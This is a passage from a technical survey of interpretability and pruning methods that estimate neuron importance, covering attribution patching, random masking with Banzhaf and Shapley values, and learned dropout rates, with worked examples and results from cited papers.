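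A learned correction reduces a head's error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The 1,600 measurements favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts may differ from its errors on others. Using past errors to choose which heads to measure also sometimes gave a larger error than measuring the heads with the largest estimates. With 16 measurements per prompt, the error was 29% larger on Qwen2.5-7B's name task and about 20% larger on facts in both models.

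### Which correction is worth its cost

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also compares most of these methods on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Each entry gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects, followed by the seconds per layer for one prompt. The curvature and averaging methods corrected the 256 largest estimates.

| Method | Names | Facts | Agreement |
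|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| Exact checks, ranked with AtP\* | 1.29%, 3.5 s | 1.72%, 2.7 s | 0.90%, 2.6 s |
| One curvature correction | 1.32%, 18.7 s | 1.76%, 18.7 s | 1.03%, 18.8 s |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
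| Slope averaged at four points | 1.31%, 74 s | 1.76%, 73 s | 0.92%, 73 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Correcting one neuron's estimate should never take more compute than removing or patching that neuron, which gives an exact measurement in one forward pass. A correction that needs its own backward pass for each neuron takes more compute and still leaves some error, so it only makes sense if the same passes can be used for many neurons at once.

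The plain gradient is usually enough for a shortlist of important neurons if the experimenter takes it at the neuron's output, uses a logit or logit difference as the score, and measures the top few hundred neurons exactly. GradDrop is worth adding when the shortlist comes from a single prompt and missing a neuron would be a serious problem. Guided-AP is better when the sizes of all the effects matter. The choice also depends on the required accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B's name task, getting the error below 1% with simple checking meant measuring 2,416 neurons per layer, which took eight times as long as Guided-AP. On the agreement task, 32 checks were enough, and simple checking was faster than Guided-AP.

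These errors are small partly because the score was a logit difference. If the score has to be the loss, saturation can make the estimates far worse, so it is safest to first remove a random sample of neurons and compare the results with the estimates. If they disagree badly, exact removal may be the only reliable option. This is practical for one layer and a few prompts, since patching all 14,336 neurons took one to two minutes per prompt on a single GPU.

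## Estimating importance by switching off random sets of neurons

Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out importance gives two duplicate units a score of zero. Random masks get around this by switching off many units at once, in a new combination on every run, so that each unit sometimes has to work without its duplicates. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights of the finished network and choose a keep probability $p$.
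2. Draw a mask in which each unit stays on with probability $p$, independently of the others.
3. Run the network under that mask on the test examples and record the average loss.
4. Repeat with new masks, using the same examples every time.
5. Estimate each unit's effect from the list of masks and losses.

The method needs only forward passes and works with any score, including accuracy, which has no useful gradient. Standard dropout layers scale up the surviving activations, so an experimenter who reuses one should undo that scaling. Otherwise, the runs will compare a missing unit with one whose activation is too large.

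### From losses to scores

Here are six runs of the three-unit network on the input (1, 2), with a target of 3. Unit 3 has an activation of 0 on this input, so its gate cannot affect the loss.

| Run | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

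The simplest estimator is the difference in means, which is the average loss over the runs with the unit off minus the average over the runs with it on. Every run contributes to every unit's score. For unit 3, the two averages are 3.42 and 5.17, so its score is −1.75. Unit 3 looks harmful because unit 1, which matters a great deal, happened to be off in two of the three runs with unit 3 on, but in only one of the three with unit 3 off.

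Linear regression corrects for such coincidences by fitting all the gates together:

$$L \approx b + \beta_1 g_1 + \beta_2 g_2 + \dots + \beta_N g_N.$$

The importance of unit $i$ is then $-\beta_i$. The last column below gives the true difference, averaged over all eight possible masks.

| Unit | Difference in means | Regression | All eight masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 4.08 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
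| 3 | −1.75 | 0 | 0 |

The exact match is luck, because units 1 and 2 interact and a linear formula cannot represent that. But the advantage of regression is general, because it estimates the other units' effects and subtracts them, while the difference in means treats them as noise.

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, measured regression's advantage over the difference in means on models built from decision trees, for which the exact answers can be computed. They switched input features on and off instead of neurons. With 20 runs per feature, the median squared error of the difference in means was 3.7% to 5.5% of the squared size of the true values, depending on the data set. For regression, the median was at most 0.12%.

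Even a method that reuses no runs did better than the difference in means. It draws a random setting of the other features, runs the model with one feature on and then off, and subtracts. Its median error was 0.2% to 1.7%. This result is compatible with *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), which proposed the difference in means and proved that reusing every run reduces the number needed by a factor of $n$, the number of things being scored. That proof concerns a worst-case guarantee that depends on how large the score can be, whereas the on-off pairs benefit because one feature usually changes the score by only a small fraction of its size.

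*Kernel Banzhaf* improves the regression further by drawing masks in pairs, where the second mask flips every gate in the first. At $p = 0.5$, the interaction between two units depends only on whether their gates agree, and flipping both gates doesn't change that. Subtracting one mask's loss from the other's therefore cancels every two-unit interaction and keeps the effects of the individual units.

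### The slope in a probability

Let $F(p_1, \dots, p_N)$ be the expected loss when each unit $i$ stays on with its own probability $p_i$, independently of the rest. It is the average of the loss over all $2^N$ masks, weighted by how likely each mask is:

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_N) = \sum_{g} L(g) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{g_i}(1 - p_i)^{1 - g_i}.$$

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced this kind of function for games in which groups of players earn a joint payoff. Splitting the masks by whether unit $i$ is on gives

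$$F = p_i\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid g_i = 1] + (1 - p_i)\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid g_i = 0].$$

Neither of the two expectations depends on $p_i$, so $F$ is a straight line in $p_i$. Its slope is the average loss with the unit on minus the average loss with it off, and the unit's importance is the negative of that:

$$I_i = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}[L \mid g_i = 0] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid g_i = 1].$$

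The difference in means estimates this quantity directly. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the coefficient in the best linear fit equals the same quantity when each mask is weighted by its probability. Both estimators therefore approach the same value as the number of masks grows.

This slope differs from the one that backpropagation computes. A gate of 0.9 passes on 90% of the unit's activation in every run, whereas a keep probability of 0.9 passes on all of it in 90% of runs and none in the others. For the saturated unit from earlier, with $L = \log(1 + e^{-6g})$, the slope in the gate at $g = 1$ is −0.015, which makes the unit look almost useless. In terms of the keep probability, the expected loss is $0.693 - 0.691p$, so the slope is −0.691 at every $p$ and gives the unit's true importance.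 Saturation doesn't distort this slope because the network only runs with the gate fully open or fully closed.

When every other unit's keep probability is 1, the slope is exactly the unit's leave-one-out importance. At lower values, it is the unit's average effect across networks that are also missing other units. For the duplicate units with $L = (1 - g_1)(1 - g_2)$, the expected loss is $(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$. If both probabilities equal $p$, each copy scores $1 - p$, which is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Neither score is more accurate, because the dropout rate is part of the definition of importance and a score is incomplete without it.

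### Banzhaf and Shapley values

At $p = 0.5$ every mask is equally likely, so a unit's importance is its average effect over all possible sets of other units. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value, and Owen showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (1975) that it equals the slope of $F$ at the midpoint. In a large network, nearly all of these sets contain about half the units. With 1,000 units, about 95% of masks leave between 469 and 531 of them on.

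The Shapley value instead gives every size of set the same total weight. It is the average of the importance over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 I_i(p)\,dp.$$

This is because a particular set of $s$ other units has probability $p^s(1-p)^{N-1-s}$ of being exactly the set that is on, and integrating that over $p$ gives $s!\,(N-1-s)!/N!$, the weight in Shapley's original formula. The table compares the measures for some simple arrangements, each of which raises the loss by 1 when it fails.

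| Unit | Leave-one-out | $p = 0.9$ | Banzhaf ($p = 0.5$) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of two duplicates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of three duplicates | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| One of two in series | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of twenty in series | 1 | 0.14 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |

Shapley values always add up to the loss with every unit off minus the loss with every unit on. The other measures don't always add up to this difference. The three duplicates each get a third of it, and the twenty units in series each get a twentieth. Light dropout also misses larger groups of duplicates. With three copies and each unit kept with probability $p = 0.9$, the other two copies are both off in only one run in a hundred.

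Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, argue for the Shapley value because it is the only rule that divides the network's whole performance among its units and also meets three conditions. A unit that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable units get equal shares, and a unit's share of the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares of each. Wang and Jia consider it unnecessary for a ranking that the shares add up to the whole performance. Without this requirement, many measures qualify, including leave-one-out and Banzhaf, and they proved that among these the Banzhaf ranking is the most robust to noise in the scores. When they valued training images by retraining a network, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out. However, that noise came from the randomness of training. A frozen network tested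 on fixed examples has no such noise, so the Banzhaf value has less of an advantage for neurons.

Estimating Shapley values also takes more care, because drawing a new $p$ for each mask, pooling all the runs and taking one difference in means gives a biased estimate. A unit is more often on when $p$ is high, so in the pooled runs an average of two thirds of the other units are on when the unit is on, and only one third when it is off. The difference therefore includes their effects. Wang and Jia proved that no way of drawing the masks makes a plain difference in means equal the Shapley value. *Owen sampling*, the method in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020), avoids the problem by drawing masks at evenly spaced values of $p$ and comparing runs with the unit on and off under each mask.

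### How many masks it takes

Suppose the loss varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Out of $M$ masks, about $Mp$ have a given unit on and $M(1-p)$ have it off, so the standard error of the difference in means is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{Mp} + \frac{1}{M(1-p)}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M\,p(1-p)}}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $p$ are both 0.5, an effect of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero with 40,000 masks. Raising $p$ to 0.9 increases the number of masks needed to about 111,000, because the unit is off in only a tenth of the masks.

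In practice $\sigma$ shrinks as fewer units go missing. If the units' effects simply add up, and removing unit $j$ raises the loss by $b_j$, the variance of the loss is $p(1-p)\sum_j b_j^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ then cancels, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j b_j^2}{M}}.$$

When $N$ units have equal effects, random masking needs about $4N$ masks to put each estimated effect two standard errors from zero. Removing the units one at a time takes $N + 1$ runs and measures each effect exactly, so in this case random masking takes more computing and is less accurate.

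Random masks do much better when only a few units matter. If ten units have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, 40 masks are enough to put the estimated effect of each of the ten two standard errors from zero, however large the network is. But among 100,000 useless units, a couple of thousand would score as high by chance, so 40 masks can't identify the ten. With 250 masks, their estimated effects are five standard errors from zero, and the chance that even one useless unit scores as high is about 3%.

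If there are many more masks than units, regression replaces $\sigma$ in the first formula with the spread left after fitting all the gates. If the units' effects add up exactly, no spread remains, and $N + 1$ suitably varied masks are enough to calculate every effect exactly. In a real network, interactions between units leave some spread, and so does noise if each run uses a different batch of examples.

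### How much of the network to switch off

Heavier dropout reveals more redundancy, but it makes the tested network less like the one people use. Ghorbani and Zou removed random filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, and found that losing about 10% was enough to destroy its performance. SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, failed after losing about 20%.

At $p = 0.5$, then, both networks would be useless under almost every mask. No single filter could restore their accuracy, so the Banzhaf values for accuracy would all be close to zero. If the score were the loss instead, the values wouldn't vanish, but they would mostly reflect differences between useless outputs. The Shapley value covers the whole range of $p$, but in Inception-v3 nearly everything it measures must come from $p$ above about 0.9, because below that there is no performance left to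 divide among the filters.

This is why people who study large networks with random masks tend to remove a small fraction at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off 5% to 10% of the components in each run when they fitted regressions to image classifiers. One reasonable approach is to plot the average loss against the ablated fraction, choose a rate at which the network retains most of its performance, and repeat the experiment at a lower rate.

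A unit whose score rises under heavier dropout may have backups, but curvature in the loss can produce the same pattern. In the three-unit network, unit 1 scores 6 when removed alone and 7 at $p = 0.5$, although no other unit duplicates it. Its score rises because the squared error grows faster when the output is already too low.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, holding each removed filter at its mean output. Their method removes the filters one by one in a random order and measures how much accuracy falls with each removal. Averaging a filter's falls over many orders gives its Shapley value. This is linked to keep probabilities because a random order can be produced by removing each filter at a random time between 0 and 1. When a given filter is removed, all the others have the same probability of having been kept, and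 that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Two shortcuts made this feasible. The first is to stop removing filters in a given order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and to count the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. Since the network fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, this saves roughly nine tenths of the work. The second is to stop sampling a filter once it is clear whether it belongs in the top hundred. The program keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the hundredth-highest score. On SqueezeNet, this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

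Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on half of a set of 50,000 images and tested them on the other half. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing twenty lowered it to 8%, and removing thirty lowered it to the level of random guessing. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. A ranking by conductance required about twice as many removals for the same drop in accuracy.

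Removing thirty well-chosen filters therefore did about as much harm as removing 1,700 random ones. This may be partly because the top hundred filters were more often in the early layers, which everything later in the network depends on. The experiment removed the filters together, so it doesn't show that any one of them is indispensable. The 36-percentage-point drop from removing the first ten could include interactions between them.

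A comparison with leave-one-out better shows the value of the extra computing. Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by the network's accuracy on a single class, such as zebras, and set aside those that were important for all classes. Removing the top forty remaining filters sharply reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact. Removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by leave-one-out, by the size of their weights or by the size of their output. For the carousel class, removing the top twenty filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy to 8%, compared with 40% for the top twenty by conductance.

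Negative scores can also identify filters worth removing. SqueezeNet, trained to tell men from women in photographs, correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. Zeroing the filters with the most negative scores on that set raised this figure to 81.9% and accuracy on the whole set from 84.9% to 91.7%, without retraining. In Inception-v3, removing the sixteen filters that most helped an attack succeed cut its success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack.

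The scoring took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes of 128 images each. However, they also report 3,000 random orders with fewer than 1,500 removals each, which would come to fewer than 4.5 million passes. Removing each filter once and testing on all 25,000 scoring images would take about 3.4 million such passes.

### Pruning a language model with forward passes only

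A backward pass through a language model needs much more memory than a forward pass, so people with a single graphics card often can't use gradient scores. Kolawole, Dery and colleagues (2024), in *Everybody Prune Now*, use random masks instead of gradients. Their method, Bonsai, prunes attention heads and MLP neurons from models with around 7 billion parameters and can run in about 20 gigabytes of memory, while the gradient-based methods they list need between 80 and 640 gigabytes.

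Bonsai has about 70,000 units to score and time for only about a thousand masks. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when the unknowns outnumber the runs, so Bonsai adds a penalty on large coefficients, which selects one. It also ranks the units beforehand by a quick measure based on their weights and activations, and leaves the highest-ranked ones permanently on. Each of the others stays on with a probability that depends on its rank, so $p_1, \dots, p_N$ differ instead of all equalling a common $p$. For each mask, Bonsai can also run the opposite one, as in *Kernel Banzhaf*. It then removes the lowest-scoring units and starts again with the smaller model.

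Kolawole and colleagues halved the size of LLaMA-2 7B this way and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The intact model's perplexity was 5.11. With 50 masks the method failed to produce a usable model. With 200 masks the perplexity was 61.6, and with 1,000 it was 22.1. Leaving out the regression raised the 200-mask figure to 146.6, and relying on the quick measure alone raised it to 405.7, so the masks clearly added information that the quick measure lacked.

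It is less clear how well the scores measure the importance of individual neurons. If 70,000 units had additive effects of similar size, the difference in means from 1,000 masks would have a standard error more than eight times as large as a typical effect. Regression with a penalty can't recover information missing from the runs. Pruning can still succeed because it removes thousands of units at a time, and these only have to matter less on average than the units it keeps. Determining whether a particular neuron matters requires far more masks or removing that neuron directly.

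Bonsai also did well against gradient methods. Kolawole and colleagues pruned LLaMA-1 7B by half, fine-tuned what was left, and got a perplexity of 10.92, compared with published figures of 11.60 for LoRAPrune and 16.41 for LLM-Pruner, which both use gradients. The three methods used different amounts of fine-tuning data, so the gap between Bonsai and LoRAPrune could have little to do with how they score importance. Bonsai took about four hours with its best settings and about 15 minutes in a rougher version.

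### Scoring larger parts

Random removal takes fewer runs when the parts being removed are large, because there are fewer of them. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight in each of its 32 layers. An expert is a block of neurons that processes only the words a routing network sends to it.

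The scores for simple arithmetic also predicted which experts mattered for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. The model solved none of the problems without the 40 highest-scoring experts. In one early layer, removing a single expert cut average accuracy on the simpler tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven together had little effect.

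Dixit and colleagues also scored the neurons of digit classifiers with 200 hidden units. Removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. The training method therefore partly determines how strongly performance depends on a few neurons.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) scores whole layers of language models. It samples the same number of masks for each number of layers kept, so that the sample doesn't cluster around one size, and records the intact model's perplexity divided by the masked model's. A second network then learns to predict this ratio from the mask. Unlike a linear regression, this network can account for interactions between layers.

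A network trained on one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. To reduce this, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, freeze the highest-scoring filters after each task and keep training the rest. They estimate the scores with the shortcuts from Neuron Shapley. With ImageNet divided into ten tasks, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 41.30% accuracy, compared with 40.15% for a rival method that stores 20,000 images from earlier tasks for retraining.

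The Shapley value is not the best ranking for every purpose. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the input features of predictive models by several measures, removed the top-ranked features and retrained the models. They could calculate exact Shapley values in four settings, and removing features in that order did the most damage in only one of them. Because they retrained the models, this result is more relevant to pruning than to experiments on a frozen network.

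## Training with dropout and learning a dropout rate for each neuron

A random mask keeps each unit with some probability, and in most of the experiments so far the experimenter chose a single probability for all units. Gradient descent can instead learn a separate probability for each unit. If the training objective rewards switching units off, training lowers the keep probability of units that the network performs well without and raises it for the rest. A higher learned dropout rate then indicates a less important unit.

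### A price for keeping each unit

Let $F(p_1, \dots, p_N)$ again be the expected loss when each unit $i$ stays on with probability $p_i$. With the network's weights frozen, training looks for the probabilities that minimise

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_N) + \lambda \sum_i p_i.$$

The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit that stays on. The slope of $F$ with respect to $p_i$ is $-I_i$, where $I_i$ is the unit's importance, so the slope of the whole expression is $\lambda - I_i$. Gradient descent therefore raises a unit's keep probability when its importance is above $\lambda$ and lowers it when its importance is below $\lambda$.

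$F$ is linear in each $p_i$, so with the other probabilities fixed, the best value of $p_i$ is 0 or 1. Training to convergence sorts the units into kept and dropped but doesn't rank them within each group. To get a ranking, one can stop early, or repeat the training with increasing penalties for keeping units and record the penalty at which each unit is dropped.

A low keep probability means that the network can do without the unit as long as it has the units that training kept. For example, suppose two duplicate units have the loss $L = (1 - g_1)(1 - g_2)$, with a penalty of 0.1 times each keep probability. If both keep probabilities start at 0.5, they rise towards 0.9. From there any slight difference between them grows, until one unit is always on and the other always off. The Banzhaf value gives each copy 0.5, but the learned probabilities make one copy look essential and the other useless,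 and which is which depends on chance.

The result can also depend on the initial keep probabilities. Suppose two units are in series, with $L = 1 - g_1 g_2$ and a penalty of 0.6 for keeping each unit. If both probabilities start at 0.5, each unit's importance is 0.5, which is below the penalty, so training removes both. If they start at 0.99, training keeps both units.

### A smooth substitute for the gate

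A gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful slope with respect to its probability, so backpropagation can't adjust the probability directly. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, used a smooth substitute to tune dropout rates automatically in large vision models, where trying many rates by hand would take too long. In each run, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and sets the gate to

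$$\tilde{g} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right).$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and $t$ is a temperature that controls how sharp the gate is. With $p = 0.7$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a gate of 0.9998 and a draw of $u = 0.2$ gives 0.005. The gate is above one half whenever $u$ is above 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. Most draws give a value close to 0 or 1, but the gate still changes with $p$. For a draw of $u = 0.29$, raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.71 moves the gate from 0.38 to 0.50.

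Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, used this gate to rank the inputs of trained networks. They started every input at a dropout rate of 0.5 and raised the penalty for keeping inputs gradually from zero, so that inputs wouldn't drop out before training had estimated their value. When the penalty was high, most inputs ended with high dropout rates, and when it was too low, every rate went to nearly 0. Each of 47 inputs got similar rates across five runs with different random seeds.

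In one test with artificial data, 20 of 40 inputs carried information, in decreasing amounts. The learned rates had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the true order. Replacing one input at a time with its mean, which is leave-one-out importance applied to inputs, gave 0.928. The learned rates did better in a second test, where Chang and colleagues predicted a song's year of release from 90 measurements of its sound, keeping only the top-ranked measurements and setting the others to zero. But another method was slightly ahead when they kept only one or two. They suggest that learned rates favour good combinations over the best individual inputs, as one would expect from a method that selects a set.

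### Learned masks in language models

The same approach works on the neurons of a frozen language model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trained about 55,000 gate parameters for GPT-2 small in under six minutes, with gates on components ranging from whole layers to single neurons. Closing a gate replaced an activation with its value on a contrasting input, as in activation patching.

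| Task | Hidden MLP neurons removed | Correct answers from what remained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the right name | 73.6% | 95.8% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| Give a later year | 90.9% | 99.2% |

Haider and colleagues chose contrasting inputs because they distrust masks learned with zero or mean ablation. Training adjusts thousands of gates at once, and it may find a combination of removals for which the remaining parts compensate by performing the task in a new way. The mask would then show how the network can be made to do the task, rather than how it normally does it. Activations from a contrasting input push the model towards the wrong answer, which makes this less likely.

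They also repeated the procedure with five random seeds on a Llama model with a billion parameters. The runs selected consistent attention heads and removed similar proportions of each layer. Those proportions would match even if each run kept a different one of several duplicate neurons, so they are weak evidence that any particular neuron is necessary.

Removing the selected units is a more direct test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) learned on-off masks for small transformers that OpenAI had trained on Python code. The gates were exactly 0 or 1 when running the network, and the backward pass used the slope of a smooth curve. Holding everything outside the selected circuit at its mean preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. The masks still kept a few parts that barely affected the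 loss, and the researchers removed some of these by hand.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) applies learned gates to attention heads, with each gate starting at about 0.99. It adds a penalty when pruning raises the loss by more than a limit the user sets.

### When the weights adapt as well

With frozen weights, only the other gates can adjust to a unit's absence. If training also changes the weights, the score measures the unit's importance after the rest of the network has adapted. Suppose two units both output $x$, and the output layer adds them to predict $2x$. If the average of $x^2$ is 1, removing either unit raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, so each has a leave-one-out importance of 1. But if the remaining unit's outgoing weight can double, the error returns to 0, and the removed unit's importance is 0.

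Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, learned dropout rates and weights together. (This is Dmitry Molchanov, whereas Pavlo Molchanov worked on the Taylor criterion.) They gave a separate rate to every weight, although the theory also allows one per neuron. Their method multiplies each weight by a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of

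$$\alpha = \frac{r}{1 - r},$$

where $r$ is the equivalent dropout rate. A penalty from Bayesian statistics favours noisier weights, so a weight stays precise only if precision improves the predictions enough.

At a rate just above 0.95, $\alpha$ is about 20 and the noise reverses the weight's sign in roughly 41% of runs. Training limits the damage by shrinking the weight. In a linear model with one input, the best weight is its ordinary value divided by $1 + \alpha$, which here is about 21. Deleting such a small weight makes little difference. Molchanov and colleagues deleted every weight with a dropout rate above this, usually without loss of accuracy or further training. A small digit classifier kept one weight in 280, and its error fell from 0.80% to 0.75%. A larger image classifier kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%.

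When the labels were random, the method dropped every weight and the network gave the same answer for every image. Networks with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5 memorised the labels. Molchanov and colleagues think their method may penalise memorisation, but say this needs more investigation.

A weight can get a high learned dropout rate even if it could have been useful. When training began from random weights, many weights were dropped before they could become useful, which reduced accuracy. Starting from a trained network mostly avoided this.

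*Push Puppet Networks* (Kubinec, 2026) applied learned dropout rates to the neurons of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The probability of keeping a neuron depends on the size of its incoming weights and on a threshold that rises with the pruning strength. Training draws a new pruning strength on most steps and uses zero for a third of them, which trains the same weights to work at many model sizes. At a pruning strength of 1.5, the pruned model ran about four times as fast as the full model, with 30% higher perplexity.

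Mozer and Smolensky rejected weight size as a measure of importance in ordinary networks. It is more informative in Kubinec's model, because a neuron with small weights is often missing during training and the other neurons are trained to work without it. The resulting score is useful for deciding which neurons to keep in a smaller model. It is a poor substitute for removing neurons from a network trained without these masks, because training with the masks affects which neurons become important.

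### How many copies does dropout produce?

Ordinary dropout, with one fixed rate, also changes how much individual units matter. If losing a unit would cause errors, training can reduce the risk by storing the same information in several units. With a dropout rate of $r$, all $k$ copies are missing at once with probability $r^k$. At a rate of 0.3, three copies are all missing 2.7% of the time. If someone later removes 60% of the units at random, this probability rises to 21.6%.

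Morcos and colleagues argued that training does not push a network to make more copies than its dropout rate requires. They tested this on digit classifiers with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, trained with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned from the correct labels and others from random ones, which they could only memorise. After training, they removed growing numbers of units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

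All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate used in their training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels. This fits the idea that networks make just enough copies to withstand dropout, but Morcos and colleagues inferred the copies from the accuracy curves rather than identifying them. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout rate, so the number of copies can't fully explain their robustness. Recognising real digits may require less stored detail than memorising arbitrary labels.

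Indirect evidence from language models also suggests that dropout creates copies. Liu and colleagues trained BERT with and without dropout, then tried to change facts stored in the finished models. One editing method, MEND, was more successful on the models trained without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout leaves several independent copies of a fact, and an edit must change all of them. A second method, ReFT, worked about equally well with and without dropout.

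### Random losses and targeted ones

Training with dropout protects a network against losing random units, but can still leave it vulnerable to losing a few particular ones. In an appendix to *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their SqueezeNet face classifier, randomly dropping half its filters throughout training. It was 95.0% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the original. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and it could lose almost half its filters, starting with the least valuable, with little harm.

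Shapley values add up to the network's total gain in performance, and the two networks performed about equally well, so the narrower range suggests that the filters contributed more evenly rather than less overall. Yet removing the 30 highest-scoring filters, about 1% of the total, still destroyed the network's performance. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 would switch off any particular set of 30 filters together in only about one in a billion masks, so the network almost never trained with that whole set missing.

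One response is to drop the most important units more often. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, estimated each unit's contribution to the correct answer and converted it into a keep probability. Their estimate passes credit back from the correct class through positive weights only, and the units' shares in a layer add up to 1. If $s$ is a unit's share, $N$ the number of units in the layer and $P$ the base keep probability, the unit stays on with probability

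$$1 - \frac{(1-P)(N-1)\,s}{\big((1-P)N - 1\big)s + P}.$$

With ten units and a base probability of 0.5, a unit with an equal share of 0.1 stays on half the time. A unit with a share of 0.3 stays on only 21% of the time, and a unit with a share of 0 always stays on.

This made the network rely on more units. In a 2,048-unit layer of a classifier for 100 kinds of image, an average of 453 units were active after standard dropout and 943 after Excitation Dropout. The largest share fell from 0.011 to 0.005. When Zunino and colleagues removed units from the finished networks, the probability of the correct answer declined more slowly, whether they removed the most salient units first, the least salient first or units at random. Accuracy also rose from 80.1% to 81.9% on a ten-class task and from 28.7% to 35.8% on a 256-class task. But a simpler version that used only the size of the activations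 reached 81.3% and 35.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on a careful estimate of importance.

Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, score each position in the last feature maps by activation times gradient, keeping only positive values. They always drop the top 1% instead of drawing at random, which in VGG16 removes about 250 of 25,000 values for each image. After training, 58% of the positions in those feature maps counted as covered in a test of how widely the network used them, compared with 13% after standard dropout and 9% without dropout. Coverage of the whole network was 38% to 40% in all three cases, so the effect was concentrated where values were dropped.

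### Choosing a mask rate to suit the network

Anyone measuring importance with random masks should first check whether the network trained with dropout, at what rate and in which layers. Ghorbani and Zou note that convolutional networks typically train without dropout in their convolutional layers. A network may therefore have trained with heavy dropout in its final layers but never with a filter missing.

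Most large language models now train without dropout. Liu and colleagues found that even brief dropout at the start of training, which others had proposed, made their models worse. But when text is scarce and a model goes through it many times, overfitting becomes a problem again, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists tuned dropout among the proposed remedies. Liu and colleagues also used dropout when fine-tuning their BERT models for particular tasks, even the models that had trained without it.

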